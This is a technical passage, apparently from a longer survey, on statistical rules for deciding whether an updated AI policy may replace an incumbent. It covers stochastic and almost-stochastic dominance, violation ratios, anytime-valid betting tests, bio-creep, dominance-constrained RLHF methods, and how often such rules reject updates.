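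Berger's result still applies to all of these methods. Forecasting a harm rarer than any in the data requires assuming that the tail continues in a regular way, and a candidate with a new kind of failure can violate that assumption. Jones and colleagues tested extrapolation over at most three orders of magnitude and assumed that users would send the same mix of queries after deployment as in testing. An update that gives a model new tools or attracts new users can change that mix.

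## Relaxed forms of dominance and tests for them

Candidate C dominates the incumbent, but no amount of data can establish this, because the two policies cause serious harm at exactly the same rate. Restricted dominance avoids this problem by ignoring part of the scale. Other relaxations keep the whole scale and let dominance fail by a stated amount. Data can establish these weaker conditions, but several of them accept candidate A, which triples the rate of serious harm, more readily than candidate B, which causes no extra harm.

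### Counting the quantiles that fall

Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues propose measuring the share of quantiles that are lower under the candidate than under the incumbent. The share is zero if the candidate dominates. It is 0.2% for A, because the quantiles between 0.1% and 0.3% fall. It is 5% for B, because those between 70% and 75% fall. Rescaling the scores with a strictly increasing function leaves the share unchanged, so a developer can use the measure with a reward model whose scores only rank responses.

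The share measures how many quantiles fall, but not how far they fall. Rare harm takes up few quantiles, so A passes at any tolerance of 0.2% or more, however severe the harm. At a tolerance of 1%, A passes and B fails. The same researchers also consider the smallest share of outcomes that must be removed from both distributions for dominance to hold among the rest. For A and B, this measure gives the same figures as the share of falling quantiles, so it has the same weakness.

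### The violation ratio

Leshno and Levy introduced almost stochastic dominance in a 2002 paper, *Preferred by "All" and Preferred by "Most" Decision Makers*. Their measure compares areas between the two distribution functions. Let V be the area where the candidate's function lies above the incumbent's, which goes against dominance, and W the area where it lies below. The violation ratio is

ε = V / (V + W).

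The candidate almost dominates if ε is no larger than a chosen tolerance below 0.5. *Tests for almost stochastic dominance* (2024) uses the term "minimum violation ratio" for the smallest tolerance at which a pair of distributions passes.

For candidate A, V is 100 × 0.002 = 0.2 and W is 50 × 0.05 + 50 × 0.10 = 7.5, so the ratio is 0.2/7.7, or about 0.026. For B, V is 2.5 and W is 3.5, so the ratio is about 0.42. A therefore passes and B fails under a seemingly strict tolerance of 0.05.

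We can work out who would agree with such a verdict. Suppose a person values each point on the scale at no less than m and no more than M. In the worst case for the candidate, every point it loses is worth M and every point it gains is worth m. The candidate still has at least as high an expected utility if MV ≤ mW, which means

M/m ≤ W/V = 1/ε − 1.

With a tolerance of 0.05, the rule therefore accepts a candidate exactly when it satisfies everyone who values no point more than 19 times as much as any other. At a tolerance of zero, that group includes everyone who prefers higher scores, and the rule is first-order dominance. At 0.5, the group includes only people who value all points equally, and the rule is a comparison of means.

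The tolerance thus limits how negatively someone can score a serious harm and still be covered by the rule. The "most" in Leshno and Levy's title therefore excludes the people who care most about rare harm. If the other scores keep their original values, a tolerance of 0.05 covers people who score a serious harm at −1,900 or higher, and a tolerance of 0.2 covers only those who score it at −400 or higher. At either tolerance, the rule accepts A even though someone who scores a serious harm at −5,000 would consider A a deterioration.

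Because the ratio is relative, large gains elsewhere also allow more harm. At a tolerance of 0.05, a policy could cause serious harm on 2.1% of tasks, 21 times the incumbent's rate, and still pass if it gave an excellent result on every other task.

### Squared ratios

The most common version in machine learning comes from del Barrio, Cuesta-Albertos and Matrán (2018). It squares the difference between the two policies at each quantile, adds up the squares where the candidate is lower, and divides by the sum of the squares over all quantiles. For A the ratio is 20/395, or about 0.051. Nitsure and colleagues extend this to second-order dominance by comparing integrated quantiles. The integrated quantile at p is p times the average of the worst share p of outcomes.

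| Measure of violation | A | A, with serious harm at −1,000 | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of quantiles that fall | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Violation ratio | 0.026 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Squared ratio, first order | 0.051 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Squared ratio, second order | 0.00009 | 0.023 | 0 | 0 |

Squaring gives large differences more weight, so the first-order squared ratio for A rises steeply when serious harm scores −1,000. An operator who uses this ratio therefore has to choose a score for serious harm, which a dominance rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

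The second-order ratio is even more lenient toward A, although second-order dominance is meant to reflect risk aversion. A's integrated quantiles are never more than 0.2 points behind the incumbent's, and they are 7.3 points ahead at the top of the distribution. The ratio squares these gaps, so the small deficit adds almost nothing to it. Even when serious harm is scored at −1,000, A passes at a tolerance of 0.05.

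Large gains also count disproportionately. Suppose an incumbent scores 50 on every task, and a candidate scores 49 on 99% of tasks and 100 on the other 1%. The candidate's mean and 99% of its quantiles are lower, but the first-order squared ratio is only 0.99/(0.99 + 25), or 0.038. Leshno and Levy's ratio is 0.66, so their rule rejects this candidate at any permitted tolerance.

### A higher mean with a limit on the tail

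A mixed rule combines the mean-improvement rule with a separate limit on the tail. If J is the expected score, r the rate of serious harm, c the candidate and b the incumbent, the rule might be

J(c) > J(b) and r(c) ≤ r(b) + δ,

where δ is a stated margin. With a margin of 0.05 percentage points, A fails, and B and C pass. No gain in the mean can justify an increase in harm beyond the margin, so the operator doesn't have to put a price on harm, only to decide how much of an increase is tolerable. The food-delivery business's separate limit on hard violations has the same structure. Feng and colleagues use a version for medical software with several performance measures, in which an update must be no worse than a margin on every measure and better on at least one.

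The tail used to compute CVaR has to be narrow enough that gains on other tasks in it don't offset the harm. A 5-point limit on the fall in CVaR stops A if CVaR is computed over the worst 1% of tasks, but not if it is computed over the worst 10%, because A's average there is higher than the incumbent's.

The mixed rule limits only the tail and the mean, so results outside the tail can get worse. A policy with 0.1% serious harm, 29.9% useless results and 70% excellent ones passes because its mean is 69.9, although it triples the share of useless results. An operator who objects to that can add another limit.

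An operator certifies an update under the mixed rule by testing the two conditions separately and accepting the update only if it passes both tests. Each test can use the full 5% error rate, since a candidate that violates either condition has at most a 5% chance of passing that condition's test. The tail condition determines the required sample size, which was about 49,000 conversations per policy in the earlier example with a margin of 0.05 points.

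### Tests of almost dominance

*Deep Dominance* (Dror, Shlomov and Reichart, 2019) introduced del Barrio and colleagues' test to language research as a way to compare training methods. In its example, a word-labeling model had higher mean and minimum accuracy when trained with the optimizer Adam than with another optimizer, RMSprop, but lower median and maximum accuracy. When these statistics disagree, comparing the whole distributions gives a single verdict. Each score came from a different training run, so the result applied to the training method. A developer about to deploy one finished model would need scores from individual tasks instead.

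*deep-significance* (Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen, 2022) implements this test, known as almost stochastic order. The null hypothesis is that the squared violation ratio is at or above the tolerance. The software calculates the ratio in the sample, resamples the scores to estimate how much the ratio varies, and adds an allowance for error to get an upper bound. The user rejects the null hypothesis if the bound is below the tolerance. Rejection is therefore evidence for almost dominance, whereas the usual tests of dominance can only find evidence against dominance.

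In simulations with two identical distributions, the test falsely reported improvement less often than standard tests or about as often, and its error rate fell as sample size grew. It also missed real improvements more often than they did. Ulmer and colleagues found that a tolerance of 0.2 balanced the two kinds of error acceptably. That tolerance may suit comparisons of accuracy between training methods, but with enough data A would pass the test, because its ratio of 0.051 is below 0.2.

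Small samples can also miss serious harm. In about half of all samples of 210 conversations, A causes none, and resampling those conversations can't produce any. The measured ratio is then usually zero, even if serious harm scores −1,000 and the true ratio is 0.84.

Nitsure and colleagues developed a test of the same kind for second-order almost dominance, and it can also certify an update. Their proof assumes that scores are bounded and vary continuously, so it doesn't cover a scale with four fixed scores. They applied tests with tolerances of 0.08, 0.25 and 0.4 to language models, and A would pass at all three.

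A single tolerance may not rank many models consistently, so they also propose a relative test. It averages each model's violation ratios against all the others and ranks the model with the lowest average first. With only two policies, this amounts to a tolerance of 0.5, so the test merely picks the policy that is closer to dominating the other. With more than two, whether a candidate ranks above an incumbent can depend on which other models are compared.

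The relative test, along with others, moved Flan-T5 from sixth place by average win rate to near the bottom. A win rate counts how often a model beats the others but not how badly it loses. However, that study's combined score used each result's percentile among all models' results, which doesn't show how far apart the results were. A catastrophic response may therefore score only slightly below a merely poor one. The ranking is much stronger evidence that tail-sensitive measures find models with many bad outputs than that they find models with a few disastrous ones.

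### Testing by betting

All of these tests assume a sample size fixed in advance. But an operator running an A/B test usually watches the results arrive and wants to stop as soon as something goes wrong. Checking repeatedly raises the false positive rate of an ordinary 5% test above 5%. *Betting on Bets* (Arnold, Choe and colleagues, 2026) constructs "anytime-valid" tests of stochastic dominance, which keep the error rate at or below the chosen level however often the operator checks and whenever they stop.

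Applied to an update, the null hypothesis is that the candidate dominates the incumbent. Imagine a skeptic who starts with one dollar and bets against that hypothesis. In each round, the operator observes one score from each policy. For a threshold x, the skeptic stakes a fraction λ of the current wealth, and the wealth changes by the factor

1 + λ[1(candidate ≤ x) − 1(incumbent ≤ x)],

where 1(·) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The skeptic wins the stake if only the candidate scores at or below x, loses it if only the incumbent does, and otherwise keeps it. If the candidate dominates, a win is no more likely than a loss at any threshold, so the skeptic can't expect to make money. A theorem known as Ville's inequality then implies that the wealth has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. An operator who raises an alarm at 20 dollars therefore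 has a false alarm rate of at most 5% over the whole experiment.

The size of the stake determines how quickly the alarm comes. If p is the probability of a win and q the probability of a loss, the average growth of the logarithm of wealth is

p log(1 + λ) + q log(1 − λ),

which is highest at λ = (p − q)/(p + q). Nobody knows p and q in advance, so the method estimates them from earlier rounds and keeps λ slightly below 1 to prevent the skeptic from losing everything.

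Because the skeptic also doesn't know where dominance might fail, the method divides the money among many thresholds before each round, with more on those where the candidate has done worse so far. Under the null hypothesis, each bet is fair or unfavorable, and so is any mixture of them. Arnold and colleagues prove that if enough of the money stays on thresholds where dominance fails, the wealth eventually grows exponentially and the alarm is certain to sound.

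For candidate A, the useful bet is on serious harm. With independent conversations, p is about 0.0030 and q about 0.0010, so the best stake is half the wealth. The logarithm of wealth grows by about 0.00052 per pair, and reaching 20 dollars takes roughly 5,700 pairs, plus some more to work out where and how much to bet. Over those pairs, A would cause about 17 serious harms and the incumbent about six. If both policies get the same tasks, and A causes harm on every task where the incumbent does, the skeptic never loses this bet and needs only about 2,200 pairs.

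The simulations compared the betting test with three established tests that resample the data, one by bootstrapping and two by subsampling. When the two distributions were identical and the tests ran continuously, all three established tests soon exceeded a 5% false alarm rate, and the rate kept climbing. The betting test stayed within its limit. In another simulation, one policy's scores were uniform between 0 and 1, and the other's were the same except that half of the scores below 0.2 dropped to zero. The betting test detected this after 116.7 observations on average, compared with 126.0 for the fastest established test. Protection against repeated checking therefore did not slow detection on average here, although this was one fairly easy problem in which a tenth of all outcomes got worse.

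The choice of thresholds can matter more. In a simulation with normal distributions, a version of the test with fixed thresholds accumulated no evidence when all of them lay outside the region where dominance failed. Versions that moved their thresholds as data arrived did almost as well as if the thresholds had been well placed from the start. An operator who already knows that serious harm is the main concern can give it some weight in the test from the beginning.

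The method also works when outcomes have an order but no agreed scores. Arnold and colleagues applied it to about 850 pairs of baseball results, comparing batters' first and third turns against the pitcher Blake Snell in a game. By the end of the 2020 season, the evidence that batters had some advantage on the third turn stood at 17.4 dollars, and it later passed 100. Separate bets on each threshold showed that the early evidence came mainly from home runs. An operator could use separate bets in the same way to see whether an alarm came from serious harm or from useless results.

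The test also works for second-order dominance if the scale has a lowest possible score. The bets then pay in proportion to how far each policy's scores fall below a threshold.

### Certifying an update while data arrive

The betting test can provide evidence that an update does not dominate the incumbent, but it cannot establish dominance, since a failure to reject may only reflect a lack of data. Swapping the two policies doesn't help, because the null hypothesis is then that the incumbent dominates, and rejecting it shows only that the update is better somewhere, which is true of A.

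To certify dominance, the operator has to bet against failure at every threshold. On a scale with a few fixed scores, Arnold and colleagues run a separate bet at each threshold and use the smallest amount that results. When that amount reaches 20 dollars, the operator can conclude that the candidate dominates. This eventually happens if the candidate is strictly ahead at every threshold, a condition C doesn't meet on the full scale. If the range starts at 0, the slowest bet needs roughly 6,400 pairs, about as many as a test with a fixed sample size needs.

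For continuous scores, the operator can draw a confidence band around each distribution function and wait until the two bands separate over a chosen range. Howard and Ramdas (2021), in *Sequential estimation of quantiles with applications to best-arm identification and A/B testing*, derive bands that hold at all sample sizes at once and are only about twice as wide as bands for a single sample size. Certifying small improvements with these bands still takes many conversations. With the paper's simplest formula, separating C from the incumbent at scores of 0 and 50 takes about 82,000 conversations per policy.

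Nobody has yet developed a powerful anytime-valid test of almost dominance, which Arnold and colleagues describe as an open problem. The mixed rule doesn't have this difficulty, because both of its conditions concern averages of bounded quantities. For the limit on serious harm, the skeptic's wealth can change in each round by the factor

1 + λ[δ + 1(incumbent causes harm) − 1(candidate causes harm)].

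If the candidate's rate is higher by δ or more, this bet doesn't make money on average, so we can certify that the increase is smaller than δ once the bet reaches 20 dollars. When both policies have a rate of 0.1% and δ is 0.05 percentage points, this takes about 50,000 pairs. A similar bet on the difference in scores tests the mean.

### Slack over repeated updates

Under Leshno and Levy's version of dominance, as under exact dominance, if each version passes against the one before, the last also passes against the first. This matters because a small tolerance may be harmless once but not after twenty updates. A tolerance of 0.05 always refers to the same group of people, those for whom no point is worth more than 19 times another. If everyone in that group prefers each version to the one before, they all prefer the last version to the first, so the violation ratio between those two versions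 can never exceed 0.05. Harm can still increase along the way, but in the example no chain of updates can push the rate of serious harm above the 2.1% that a single update could reach.

The squared ratio gives no such protection. If the incumbent scores 50 on every task, and each update raises a new 1% of quantiles by 50 points while lowering all the others by 1 point, every update has a squared ratio of 0.038. After twenty updates, 80% of tasks score 30 and 20% score 81, so the mean has fallen from 50 to 40.2. The squared ratio between the first and last versions is 0.62, so the first is closer to dominating the last than the last is to dominating the first.

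If a test lets each update lower a small share of quantiles, the share that ends up lower after several updates can be as large as the sum of those shares, but no larger. Twenty updates that each lower a different 5% of quantiles could together lower all of them. The same few quantiles can also fall every time. If those are the lowest quantiles, the worst outcomes keep getting worse while the share stays small.

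Margins in a mixed rule add up too. If each update may raise the rate of serious harm by 0.05 percentage points, twenty updates can raise it from 0.1% to 1.1%. If each may raise the rate by half its current value, ten updates can take it from 0.1% to 5.8%. An operator can prevent this by measuring the margin from the original policy, which keeps the rate at or below 0.15% however many updates follow. But if a later version lowers the rate to 0.02%, that limit would still allow the next update to raise it to 0.15%.

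### Bio-creep and false acceptances

Feng and colleagues simulated these choices for diagnostic software, with a margin of 5 percentage points on both sensitivity and specificity. In the bio-creep simulation described earlier, each loss was 2.5 points and each gain 1.25, so every two proposals lowered each measure by 1.25 points. In a second simulation, proposals improved for a while and then alternately declined and improved. In a third, every proposal beat the version in use by 4 points on both measures.

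| Each proposal must pass against | Final sensitivity, slow decline | Final sensitivity, rises and declines | Average sensitivity over time, steady gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last approved version | 0.715 | 0.801 | 0.771 |
| The original version | 0.779 | 0.749 | 0.779 |
| All approved versions, with a limit on total errors | 0.778 | 0.799 | 0.753 |
| No updates allowed | 0.788 | 0.697 | 0.682 |

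Comparing each proposal only with the last approved version let sensitivity drift down by 7 points in the slow decline. Comparing it only with the original prevented that but didn't protect later improvements, so in the second simulation the software lost much of what it had gained. Requiring a proposal to pass against every approved version avoided both problems but delayed good updates, so its average was lower when every proposal was an improvement.

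The stricter method also controls how false acceptances build up over many updates. Anytime-valid tests don't, because their guarantee covers repeated looks at one candidate, and each new candidate starts a new test. Feng and colleagues set a budget for the expected number of bad approvals, such as 0.2 over any fifteen consecutive periods. Each new proposal uses up part of the budget, and the operator gets that part back once the proposal's test is far enough in the past. If the budget were never restored, the tests would eventually become so strict that almost nothing could pass.

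The method can compare a proposal with many earlier versions without dividing the error rate among them, because it tests against the oldest version first and stops at the first failure. A bad proposal can therefore be accepted only if it wrongly passes the first comparison it should fail, and the probability of that is at most the chosen error rate.

These guarantees assume that the software's users and tasks stay broadly the same. In one simulation, the relative quality of the versions changed over time, and updates that were worse on average looked better at times. The stricter method approved some of them, and final sensitivity was 0.633, compared with 0.773 for software that was never updated. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could do a full review every couple of years and an automatic rule could handle the updates in between.

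## How conservative dominance rules are in practice

Researchers have trained several systems with dominance as a goal or a constraint. The results give some idea of what is lost by requiring dominance, although most of the methods enforce something weaker. Researchers who looked for a strict order between pairs of finished models have rarely found one.

### Training a language model for lower costs

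Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses that people are likely to prefer. A variant called Safe RLHF adds a cost model, which gives more harmful responses a higher cost, and limits the average cost. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, replace that limit with a condition on the whole distribution of costs. Their method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), maximizes

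E[reward] − β × (divergence from the starting model),

subject to

∫ max(Q_s(p) − Q_n(p), 0) dp ≥ κ, from p = 0 to p = 1.

Here Q_s(p) and Q_n(p) are the p-quantiles of cost for the starting model and the new one, and the developer chooses β and κ. Wherever the new model's quantile is lower, the difference counts toward κ. Training repeats three steps:

1. Sample responses from the model, score them with the cost model, and compute the quantiles of cost.
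2. Compare each quantile with the starting model's and add up the reductions. The method smooths this comparison so that training can follow its gradient.
3. Adjust the model to increase the reward plus λ times the total reduction. Raise λ while the total is below κ, and lower it when the total is above κ.

The developer can also give some quantiles more weight. CVaR weighting counts only the worst responses, while exponential weighting counts every response but gives worse ones more weight.

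Chittepu and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-3B, a model with three billion parameters, after fine-tuning it to follow instructions. They set κ at 10. For Safe RLHF, they limited average cost to −10 because the starting model's average was about zero. They trained each version three times.

| Model | Safe responses | Less harmful / tied / more harmful than Safe RLHF on HarmBench | Helpfulness against Safe RLHF |
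|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55% | 11.5 / 20.4 / 68.1% | – |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38.0 / 22.2 / 39.8% | similar |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | 28.0 / 52.2 / 19.9% | similar |
| RAD, CVaR weights | 97% | 28.6 / 46.5 / 24.9% | lower |
| RAD, one quantile only | 88% | 39.6 / 28.6 / 31.8% | lower |

The cost model used in training also judged which responses were safe, so the results could favor models that had learned its quirks. HarmBench is a more independent check because its harmful requests weren't used in training and a separate model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, judged the responses. With equal weights, RAD did no better than Safe RLHF on either measure. The versions with CVaR and exponential weights did somewhat better on both, but some HarmBench figures varied by 10 points or more between runs, so three runs can't establish small differences.

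CVaR weighting made responses safer but somewhat less helpful, while exponential weighting reduced helpfulness little or not at all. One possible reason is that exponential weights still reward improvements in ordinary responses.

### A constraint that ignores losses

RAD's constraint adds up the gains at the quantiles that improve and ignores the losses at those that get worse, so a model can satisfy it without dominating the starting model. In the numerical example, if we treat a lower score as a higher cost, the gains total 7.5 points for candidate A, 3.5 for B and 2.0 for C. With κ set to 3, the constraint would accept A and B and reject C, the only one of the three that dominates the incumbent.

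With equal weights, RAD's constraint is even looser than a limit on average cost. The reduction in average cost equals the gains minus the losses, so any model that cuts average cost by 10 has gains of at least 10 and satisfies RAD's constraint too. Unsurprisingly, this version gave about as many safe responses as Safe RLHF. Chittepu and colleagues argue that losses typically approach zero late in training, in which case the two constraints coincide.

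The benefit of RAD seems to come from weighting the tail, but CVaR weighting alone doesn't prevent losses from being ignored. Over the worst 10% of tasks, A's gains average 25 points and its losses only 2, so A would pass a constraint on the gains. An operator who wants to enforce dominance has to check the losses separately.

Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport*, measure how much more or less likely training has made the responses that people preferred and those they rejected. They sort the two lists of numbers, match the lowest with the lowest and so on, and penalize each pair in which the rejected response has the higher number. However, a better distribution of these numbers doesn't guarantee a better distribution of outcomes for users.

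Chittepu and colleagues' results also show how a dominance rule could block a safety improvement. The CVaR-weighted model had a higher average cost than the Safe RLHF model but a lower average over the costliest responses, so neither model dominates the other in the first or second order. If the Safe RLHF model had been the incumbent, a first- or second-order dominance rule would have rejected the CVaR-weighted model, even though it gave more safe responses.

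### Improvement for every user

A single score can hide disagreement among users about which outcomes are better. Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization*, seek a new policy that dominates the old one under each user's ranking of the outputs. Their method, SDPO, moves probability from one output to another only if every user ranks the second at least as high. No user can then be worse off in expectation, whatever values they attach to their ranking.

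The experiment used two simulated users, called rankers, to judge routes in a simple navigation task. Both preferred short routes, but only Ranker 2 also preferred to avoid certain gray areas. The rewards below are changes from the starting policy, in standard deviations of that policy's reward.

| Method | Ranker 1 | Ranker 2 | Equal mix of both rewards | Paired samples, Ranker 1 | Paired samples, Ranker 2 |
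|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | +0.84 | −0.40 | +0.55 | 79.0% | 36.4% |
| Self-play | +1.80 | −0.22 | +1.77 | 100% | 41.0% |
| SDPO | +0.62 | +0.44 | +1.09 | 100% | 98.8% |

The last two columns apply the idea behind Strassen's coupling theorem. Farajzadeh and colleagues drew 100 routes from each policy and counted how many they could pair so that the ranker preferred the new route in each pair. A figure of 100% means the new policy dominates in the sample. SDPO reached 100% for Ranker 1 and came very close for Ranker 2.

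Self-play, which trains a policy on comparisons between its own routes, raised Ranker 1's reward by 1.80 and lowered Ranker 2's by 0.22. On the equal mix of rewards, SDPO gained about two fifths less than self-play, which is one estimate of how much improvement is lost by protecting Ranker 2. But SDPO gained twice as much as the reward-model method, which trained directly on the rankers' true rewards, so the choice of training algorithm also matters. Results from one small task can't separate the algorithm's effect from the effect of requiring dominance.

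Improving a policy while protecting every user becomes harder as the number of users grows. Suppose there are eight possible outputs and each user ranks them independently at random. With two users, an average of 5.3 outputs have an alternative that both users prefer, so SDPO can move probability away from them. With five users the average falls to 1.3, and with ten to 0.05, which leaves almost nothing to improve. Real users agree more than this, especially about serious harm, but most changes to a product with millions of users will still cause some disagreement among them.

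### Training that replaces one incumbent after another

*Beyond Expectations* builds an acceptance rule into training. The algorithm trains a copy of the current model. At each step it finds the threshold where the copy's expected shortfall compares worst with the current model's, and adjusts the copy to improve there. Once the copy beats the current model by a set margin at every threshold in a chosen range, it replaces the current model and the process repeats. If the copy doesn't meet this condition within a fixed number of steps, the algorithm stops and returns the current model.

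The range can't include the lowest possible score, because every policy's expected shortfall there is zero, so no copy can be ahead. The margin therefore turns the test into a form of restricted dominance. In the numerical example, B and C can pass only if the range starts above 0, because they cause serious harm exactly as often as the incumbent. If the range covers scores from 50 to 100, all three policies pass, A by 2.3 points and B and C by 1.0 each.

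On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the method classified 91.2% correctly, compared with 91.4% for ordinary training, and had a lower average loss (0.293 compared with 0.339). In a navigation task with a cliff, the two methods had nearly equal expected returns, 0.484 and 0.479, but the agent fell off more often with ordinary training. The researchers had tuned the task so that the safe and risky routes earned about the same reward on average. The result shows that dominance can favor the safer policy when average returns are nearly equal, but not how much reward an operator would lose when the risky route earns more.

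*Stochastic Dominance Driven First-Order Policy Optimization for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Kaya, Kaheman and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to several scores at once. Suppose an operator scores helpfulness and safety separately. For every pair of thresholds, one on each scale, we can compare how likely the candidate and the incumbent are to fall at or below both. Higher orders of dominance compare integrals of these probabilities, as second-order dominance does for one score. The paper's algorithm, ORDO, measures the candidate's worst violation, which is the largest amount by which it trails the incumbent at any pair of thresholds. It then trains the candidate to reduce that amount. If the amount becomes negative, the candidate is ahead at every pair.

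Under some technical assumptions, ORDO reaches a policy that no other policy in the class under consideration beats by more than a small amount ε at all pairs of thresholds at once. *Beyond Expectations* proves a similar result for a single score.

This guarantee means only that no alternative dominates the final policy, so the final policy may still not dominate the original one. With a single score, the policy with the highest mean always meets this guarantee, since a policy that was ahead of it at every threshold would have a higher mean. Among the incumbent and the three candidates, A therefore qualifies despite tripling the rate of serious harm. An operator who wants protection against harm also has to check that each new policy dominates the one it replaces.

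### The price of controlling the tail

*SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a method for simulated robots, tests whether recent costs look consistent with a specified reference distribution of acceptable costs. Training pursues reward if they do, and otherwise ignores reward and reduces cost until they do.

The test treats every cost above the limit as equally bad, so a slight violation counts the same as a catastrophe. Below the limit, it measures any difference from the reference distribution, so a shift toward lower costs can also count as a deviation. It is therefore not a test of dominance. The experiments are still useful because they compare limits on the average with limits on the tail. The table shows the share of episodes within the cost limit during the last fifth of training, and the average return in episodes that met the limit.

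| Task | Limit on average cost: share within limit | Return | SteinGate: share within limit | Return | Extreme-value method: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 25.8% | 19.21 | 98.7% | 9.77 | 3.68 |
| CarGoal | 25.7% | 22.86 | 99.8% | 12.65 | 3.23 |
| PointCircle | 77.5% | 47.16 | 99.2% | 46.15 | 44.27 |
| CarCircle | 57.8% | 18.24 | 99.7% | 16.77 | 15.64 |

SteinGate gave up 45–49% of the return on the two tasks where robots had to reach goals among hazards, but only 2–8% on the two where they moved in circles. The extreme-value method, which models the worst costs directly, kept at least 98.8% of episodes within the limit on every task. It was about as safe as SteinGate but had much lower returns on the goal tasks. The return lost in making the tail safer therefore depends heavily on the task and the training method, and a developer who finds the loss too large may just need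 a better method.

### How often the rules refuse

Dror and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the better of two language-labeling models, using 510 pairs of models or training settings. A test for strict stochastic order produced a winner in five comparisons (0.98%). Requiring a higher mean and a smaller standard deviation produced a winner in 49.01%. The almost stochastic order test always produced a winner, because at its loosest tolerance it picks whichever model is closer to dominating.

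The 0.98% figure is only a rough guide to how often strict dominance holds. Dror and colleagues tested for a strict order with the Mann–Whitney U test, which checks whether a random score from one model tends to beat a random score from the other. Dominance implies this tendency, but a model can have it without dominating, and the test can also miss small differences. The scores also came from different training runs, so the share for deployed policies could be higher or lower.

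One of their examples shows why someone might still want a rule that uses more than the mean. A model trained with variational dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, had a mean score of 0.885, compared with 0.877 without dropout. But its worst run failed almost completely, scoring 0.012, compared with 0.555 without dropout. The mean-improvement rule would have selected the model with dropout, while the almost stochastic order test favored the one without it, with a violation ratio of only 0.028.

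Even tests of average improvement often reject updates when they require high confidence. In the Mountain Car experiment by Thomas and colleagues, the test with the most cautious bound never approved a new policy in 100 trials with 50 trajectories each, although better policies existed. Wrong acceptances were far rarer than the 5% allowed, so some of the rejections came from more caution than the users had asked for.

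*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the same kind of procedure to language models, but uses an upper bound on unsafe behavior instead of a lower bound on the mean. A result of "No Solution Found" may mean that the candidate is unsafe, or only that there was too little data to show that it is safe.

### A simple estimate of refusals

We can estimate how many improvements a dominance rule would refuse even if the operator knew the true distributions. Suppose a scale has n + 1 scores, so two policies can differ at n thresholds. Suppose also that an update slightly changes the distribution function at each threshold, and that these changes are independent, equally likely to be good or bad, and contribute about equally to the mean.

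Half of all updates then raise the mean. First-order dominance requires a good change at every threshold, which has a probability of 1/2ⁿ. Second-order dominance requires that the running total of the contributions, starting from the lowest score, never fall below zero. A classical result about random walks gives the probability of that as

(2n)! / (n! × n! × 4ⁿ).

On a four-score scale like the one in the numerical example, 12.5% of updates pass the first-order test and 31.25% pass the second-order test. Among updates that raise the mean, 75% fail the first-order test and 37.5% fail the second-order test.

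Assuming independence is probably too pessimistic, because a better model often improves at many thresholds at once. Suppose instead that the changes are normally distributed and any two have a correlation of one half. We can write each change as its own random number minus a shared one. All the changes are improvements exactly when the shared number is the smallest of the n + 1 numbers, so the probability of first-order dominance is 1/(n + 1).

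| Scores on the scale | Improvements in the mean refused by second-order rule, independent changes | Refused by first-order rule, independent changes | Refused by first-order rule, correlated changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 37.5% | 75% | 50% |
| 11 | 65% | 99.8% | 82% |
| 101 | 89% | almost 100% | 98% |

On the four-score scale, correlation also lowers the refusal rate under the second-order rule, to about 24%. A finer scale leads to more refusals because the candidate can fail at more points. An operator can reduce refusals by merging scores, but merging serious harm with useless results would hide the outcomes that matter most.

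The assumption of equal contributions is unrealistic for rare harm, which usually contributes very little to a change in the mean. If its contribution is negligible and the changes stay independent, the second-order rule rejects 62.5% of improvements on the four-score scale instead of 37.5%. Half of all improvements slightly raise the rate of serious harm, which is enough to fail them at the lowest threshold however much good they do. The mixed rule avoids many of these rejections by allowing a small margin.

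These figures describe hypothetical updates, and a developer who deliberately trains for safety should do better. But the figures leave out sampling error, and sampling error leads to more refusals. An operator who demands proof of dominance would also refuse most candidates that leave the rate of serious harm unchanged, no matter how much data the operator collects.

### Releasing a candidate to part of the traffic

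An operator might hope to make a candidate acceptable by releasing it to only a few users. If a randomly chosen fraction w of tasks goes to the candidate and the rest to the incumbent, the combined distribution function is

H(x) = (1 − w)F(x) + wG(x),

so its difference from the incumbent's is

H(x) − F(x) = w[G(x) − F(x)].

Every gap shrinks in proportion to w, but none changes sign, so the combination dominates the incumbent exactly when the candidate does. The same is true for the mean-improvement rule and for second-order dominance, where the differences in area under the curves also shrink in proportion to w. Leshno and Levy's violation ratio doesn't change either, because w multiplies both of the areas it compares.

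If A handles 1% of a million tasks, it adds 20 serious harms instead of 2,000. Both dominance rules still reject this smaller release because it raises the rate of serious harm from the incumbent's 0.1% to 0.102%.

A rule with a fixed margin, by contrast, can allow A to be released in stages. A raises the rate of serious harm by 0.2 percentage points, so releasing it to 25% of tasks raises the overall rate by 0.05 points, which just meets a 0.05-point margin. If the operator then compares each stage with the one before, three more steps of 25% also pass, and A ends up handling every task. To prevent this, the operator can apply the margin to the harm rate on the tasks A handles, or compare every stage with the original incumbent.

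A partial release is still a good way to gather data. Detecting A's higher rate of serious harm takes about 6,200 conversations per policy, in which A would cause about 19 serious harms and the incumbent about six. The operator can then withdraw A before it reaches everyone.

The formula assumes that one policy handles each task from beginning to end. Thomas and colleagues, like Kakade and Langford, also consider policies that mix the incumbent and the candidate at each step. Such a mixture can produce outcomes that neither policy would produce alone. Suppose a task has two steps that must use the same file format. The incumbent always uses one format and the candidate always uses another, so both always succeed. A policy that picks between them at random at each step fails half the time.

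### Using a candidate only where it dominates

An update that fails the dominance test overall can pass if the operator applies it only in some contexts. Suppose the operator sorts tasks into contexts, such as medical questions and translation requests, before responding. The operator can then use the candidate in any context where it dominates the incumbent and keep the incumbent elsewhere. The combined policy dominates the incumbent because its overall distribution function is a weighted average of the distribution functions for each context, and none of these is higher than the incumbent's at any threshold.

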